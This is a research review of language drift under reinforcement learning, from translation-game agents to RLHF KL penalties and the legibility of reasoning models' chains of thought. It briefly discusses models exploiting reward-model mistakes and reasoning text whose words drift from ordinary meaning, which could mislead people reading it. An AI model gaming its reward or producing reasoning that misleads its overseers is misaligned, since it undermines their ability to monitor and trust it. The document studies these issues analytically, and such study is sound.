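A wider range of tasks can also hold meanings in place. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, proved this for a small game in which an instructor sees a shape and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor presses a button. Let I be the probability that the instructor gives the right command, and E the probability that the executor obeys it. Under training on the reward,

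```
I changes in proportion to E − 1/2
E changes in proportion to I − 1/2
```

If I and E initially sum to less than 1, both end at zero. The instructor then always gives the wrong command and the executor always does the opposite of what it is told, which earns the full reward. For example, with E at 0.6 and I at 0.3, E falls twice as fast as I rises. Once E drops below one half, I falls too.

The same executor can also serve a second instructor, whose task requires the opposite button for each shape. If the two instructors start out identical, their effects on E cancel at first. As long as E starts above one half, each instructor does better by using the words in their ordinary sense, and the executor then learns to obey more reliably. Jacob and colleagues proved that drift can't occur in this case.

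They then trained agents on a strategy game in which the instructor picks from 500 instructions written by people. This kept the grammar from drifting, but the meanings of the instructions still drifted. The executor sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen, apparently because spearmen are slightly stronger and building them helped it win. The probability of building the wrong unit, summed over unit types, was 2.98 after training on one version of the game and 1.98 after training on three. When paired with an instructor that imitated people, the executor trained on three versions won 61% of its games, and the executor trained on one version won 48%.

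The most recent evidence comes from large language models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found more drift in models rewarded for final answers that can be checked than in models given supervised fine-tuning, when the task was new to the model. Copies of one model, trained on the same task with different random seeds, also became less able to read each other's text.

### The image reward since 2019

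No published study appears to have repeated the image reward in the translation game. Lu and colleagues trained an image matcher of the same kind, but used it only to measure drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues left images out of their comparison.

In the closest later test, Lazaridou and colleagues retrained their speakers with a fixed listener. Much like Lee and colleagues' matcher, this listener had learned to pick out images from human captions and did not adapt to the speaker. People's success rate rose from 69% to 75% with a speaker trained by REINFORCE and a KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% with one of the rerankers. It fell from 71% to 68% with supervised mixing and hardly changed with the best reranker. If each figure is based on 400 judgements, as in their main experiment, even the larger gains are only about 1.9 standard errors.

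Both listeners saw the pictures, so the experiment tests the effect of a listener that can't adapt, not the effect of images. In the 2019 study, Agent B could learn that "punk" meant a child, but the image matcher could not because its weights were fixed. Some of the benefit of the image reward may have come from adding a fixed model trained on human English. Lee and colleagues could have checked this by rewarding messages that a frozen copy of the pretrained Agent B also translated correctly, without using images. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) used a frozen listener in a game without pictures, partly so that the listener could not adapt to a speaker's innovations.

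Two studies of image captioning suggest that image-based rewards need not ruin the language. In *Know your audience* (2022), the reward was the difference in accuracy between two listeners who picked out images, and the captions drifted little in grammar or meaning. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) used REINFORCE to train a captioner to help a fixed image-retrieval model find the right picture. On a dataset with noisy web captions, its captions helped people identify images better than the original human ones did. But the only task in both studies was identifying the image. Neither tested whether an image reward can keep English from drifting when there is a separate reward for German, as in the translation game.

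Researchers who train agents on visual tasks still take more direct precautions against language drift. *What You Think is What You See* (2026), for example, froze the language model and trained only the parts that process images, to avoid both the risk of drift and the computation needed to update the model.

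## How the result is used in arguments about reinforcement learning and lost meaning

Lee and colleagues worked with two small translation models, but they describe their findings as "generally applicable to policy gradient fine-tuning of generative language models". If so, the result matters for much larger models, whose words people rely on. The argument from drift to lost meaning has four steps:

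1. Training rewards a model for an outcome, such as a good German sentence or a correct answer.
2. The reward doesn't depend on whether the words along the way keep their ordinary meanings.
3. Some of those words therefore change meaning during training.
4. People who read the words in their ordinary sense are misled.

The model that wrote "punk" for "child" fits all four steps. But step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because a reward that doesn't depend on meaning allows words to shift but doesn't cause them to. In the translation game, the shift was caused by accidental associations that Agent B then learned. Other kinds of training may or may not have a similar cause.

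### Who makes the argument

Few writers on AI safety seem to mention the 2019 paper. The clearest exception is Noukhovitch and colleagues, who cite it for the term "language drift" and call drift "inherent to RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Noukhovitch and colleagues group drift with the alignment tax (worse performance on other tasks after such training) and reward over-optimisation (the learned reward keeps rising while the text gets worse by people's standards).

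Others make similar arguments without drawing on the paper. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, by Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller, takes its notion of drift from Lazaridou and colleagues. A reader's comment on Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's *Will AI systems drift into misalignment* mentions "language drift after RL", also without referring to the translation game. That post is about a model's aims, which are separate from its words. Clymer and his co-authors point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model with no training in harmlessness or honesty, still produces mostly benign reasoning.

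The problems that Noukhovitch and colleagues group together can occur separately. Over-optimisation happens only when the reward differs from what people want. In the translation game, the German did improve while the English got worse, so drift there is closer to an alignment tax, because the agents lost an ability that the reward did not measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes both problems. When the model was trained with a learned reward for helpfulness, its score rose while its performance on programming contests fell. But the model's reasoning mixed languages even when the reward came from simple rules that checked the answers.

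A model can also lose fluency when its reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model maximises its expected reward by always producing the single highest-scoring text, which they call distribution collapse. Poor English after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the reward was wrong, or that any word changed meaning.

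### The step to RLHF

Step 2 is doubtful for RLHF because the reward model scores the same text that people will read. It is trained on human judgements and usually stays fixed while the language model is trained, so it can't learn that "punk" means a child, as Agent B did. The language model can still learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, but that is a separate problem, called over-optimisation.

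RLHF also usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. For an input x and an output y, the reward becomes

```
R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π0(y | x) )
```

Here r is the original reward, π is the model in training, π0 is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own outputs is the KL divergence.

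The penalty includes the term β × log π0(y | x), which resembles the language-model reward of 2019 but also depends on the French source, x. Lee and colleagues' language model scored translations without the French. A frozen copy of Agent A would take "enfant" as input and assign "punk" a very low probability as its translation, so this kind of penalty can protect meaning as well as fluency.

Korbak and colleagues show what the penalised training aims for. The best possible model is

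```
π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z
```

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. They read this as Bayesian inference, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof. Solving the formula for r and putting the result into the training objective gives

```
average reward − β × KL(π, π0)  =  β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*)
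```

The term with Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

An invented example shows how much the choice of reference model matters. Suppose that Agent A can send only two messages, one with "child" and one with "punk", and that "punk" earns 1 more in task reward. An English-only language model gives "punk" a log-probability 4 lower. The pretrained Agent A, which sees the French, gives it one 12 lower. The formula then yields these probabilities of sending "punk":

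| β | Penalty uses English-only model | Penalty uses pretrained Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 12% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The better reference model preserves the meaning at the two higher strengths, but not if the reward is large enough or β is small enough. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing these settings.

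The poor results for KL penalties in the translation game are weak evidence on this, because Lu and colleagues and Noukhovitch and colleagues both used English-only language models as the reference. Work outside the game gives other reasons for doubt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early at the same KL distance. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that the constraint becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted agent's behaviour. A KL penalty would also do little to prevent the pragmatic drift that Lazaridou and colleagues describe, because a reference model might have given "Mike has a hat" a fairly high probability.

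### The step to chains of thought

The argument fits reasoning models better. These models write a chain of thought before their answer, and much of their training is reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), which bases the reward on a check of the final answer. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero depended on whether its answer was correct and whether it put its reasoning inside tags. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

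For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. It tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, and the model performed about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

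Mixing languages is a weak example of lost meaning, because a Chinese word in an English sentence can keep its usual meaning. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people mix languages too. DeepSeek's added reward, like the 2019 language-model reward, does not measure whether words keep their meaning, so a chain of thought could score perfectly while using English words in the wrong sense.

Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of language mixing. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions in neither English nor Chinese, models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs mixed languages more than the models they started from. Restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so mixing may sometimes be useful.

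### The dispute over illegible reasoning

Some chains of thought are much harder to read than a mixture of two languages. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models and found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases and random words before returning to a coherent answer. Claude models were more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way. Cutting off the reasoning once it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the models were still using the text.

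The result for R1 depended on which company hosted the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host. Both runs used 100 difficult science questions with three answers each, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning for illegibility.

| Host | Mean illegibility | Graded 7 or higher | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
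| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

On the questions where Jose's run was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. This points more to a faulty installation at the first host than to a private language that helps the model reason. Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that illegible text might still help a model, even if legible text would help it more. The rerun covered only R1, so it doesn't settle the findings for R1-Zero or QwQ. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and the limits of using language models to grade it.

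The wider discussion on LessWrong, the forum where nostalgebraist posted the rerun, is about whether odd reasoning text is semantic drift at all. One contributor argues that most of it is ordinary human shorthand. For example, a newer DeepSeek model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one, so it looks more like an imitation of people's notes than an efficient new code. OpenAI's o3 wrote stranger text, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", but the contributor suspects a flaw in how OpenAI trained it.

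Critics reply that they predicted only that familiar words would take on new uses, not that a whole new language would emerge, and that this happened in o3 even before its safety training. In their view, other companies' models may be readable only because those companies trained on readable reasoning or rewarded it. The sceptics answer that if undisclosed training can explain every readable model, no readable model could count against the claim. This is a fair objection, and more examples of odd text won't resolve it. A better test would compare two training runs that differ only in whether anything keeps the reasoning in ordinary language.

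### Sullivan and Koller's theorems

Sullivan and Koller try to settle by proof what RLVR allows. They define a model's language drift as

```
LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(z, y | x), π(z, y | x) )
```

where z is the chain of thought, y is the answer, and P is the distribution of what people would write. They treat P as fixed but unknown. Their three theorems assume texts of limited length, and models that give every possible text at least some probability:

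1. A model can drift without limit while its expected reward never falls.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset has a finite limit on drift, provided that the model's fit to the data never gets worse.
3. For any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher best reward.

The first proof blends the starting model with a second model that writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, then always gives the right answer. Reward and drift both rise as the second model's share of the blend grows. This proves that a path exists along which they rise together, but not that training tends to follow it. The limit in the second theorem is finite but can be enormous, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised run may drift more than an RLVR run in practice.

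The third theorem is weaker than it sounds because the definition of drift covers answers as well as wording. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time, and a model explains each answer, right or wrong, exactly as people do. If the model is also wrong 10% of the time, its drift is zero. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, its drift is 0.37. The drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, so a model that is always right has infinite drift even if it reasons in plain English.

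Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still changes what the reasoning means. If a model copies people's faulty reasoning on a problem they usually get wrong, and then gives the right answer, the reasoning must mean something different. But the model could instead write the correct reasoning that people occasionally produce, with every word in its usual sense.

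The third theorem is compatible with the 2019 results, even though the rewards that limited drift raised the task score there. The theorem is about the best reward that any model could achieve within a limit, while the 2019 scores are what particular training runs reached. Loosening a limit can't lower the best possible reward, because every model allowed before is still allowed, but it can make a good model harder to find, as it probably did for Agent A. An unreadable code might exist that would have beaten every version in the experiment, but training on the task reward alone didn't find it.

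For the same reason, the theorem can't predict how much performance a model loses when it is kept readable. Sullivan and Koller suggest that the theorem may explain DeepSeek's small loss in coding, but they don't establish how quickly reward falls as the limit tightens, and they haven't yet tested it experimentally.

### The experiment on three small models

Their experiment instead tests the hypothesis that drift depends on whether a model can already solve the task. If it can, reinforcement learning mostly has to bring out existing abilities, so the model's language should stay the same. If the task is new to the model, the search for new behaviour should change its language too.

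Sullivan and Koller trained three base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using RLVR and supervised fine-tuning with five random seeds each. They then cut each chain of thought off at ten points and had three other small models predict the answer it was leading to, without showing them the question. They treated reasoning as more legible when its answer was easier to predict. The last column gives the legibility of the RLVR models minus that of supervised models with similar accuracy, summed over the cut-off points.

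| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after supervised training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma, 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Llama and Gemma became less legible under RLVR, but Qwen did not. Before training, Qwen already gave the right answer as its first or last answer about 61% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the other two. Much of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after answering. This fits the hypothesis, but Qwen was also the largest and most accurate model, so a comparison of three models can't show whether the difference comes from the novelty of the task or from general ability.

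The legibility test doesn't directly measure meaning either. Reasoning that skips steps or leaves the calculation to the end is harder to guess from, even if every word has its usual sense. The supervised models had also learned to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, a format the guessing models may have known well. In one example, a Llama model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a shift in what the words refer to, but it could also be a mistake in reasoning. The evidence for "punk" was stronger, because the model made the same substitution repeatedly and Agent B translated it correctly.

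Sullivan and Koller list the small models and the single dataset as limitations, and note that the drift was milder than in the reasoning of some of the largest models.

### How closely the translation game matches

Agent B adapted to its partner's odd messages, which a fixed reward model in RLHF cannot do. A reasoning model is more like the agents in the translation game, because the same network writes and reads the chain of thought, and training changes both abilities together.

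But Agent B saw only the message, while a reasoning model can also see the question when it writes its answer, so its chain of thought may contain words that it barely uses. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model. A strange word might therefore have no meaning for the model, rather than a new one. Sullivan and Koller tested whether their models used the chain of thought by swapping in a different one, which sharply lowered the probability of the original answer in most runs. The models did use the text as a whole, but the test doesn't show what any particular word meant to them.

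The 2019 agents were also tiny and had learned their English from translated talks, whereas a large language model uses the same words across a much wider range of subjects. Jacob and colleagues' results suggest that this variety helps keep meanings stable. Greater size alone may not help, since Noukhovitch and colleagues' six-layer Transformers lost more English than their small recurrent networks did.

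Finally, Lee and colleagues used no KL penalty to keep Agent A close to its starting point. This matters less for the comparison with reasoning models than with RLHF, because reasoning models can also be trained with a weak penalty or none. Sullivan and Koller list no KL penalty among their training settings. DeepSeek used one with a β of only 0.001 and, every 400 steps, replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Such a penalty can slow a model's drift from its original language, but it doesn't limit how far the model eventually drifts.
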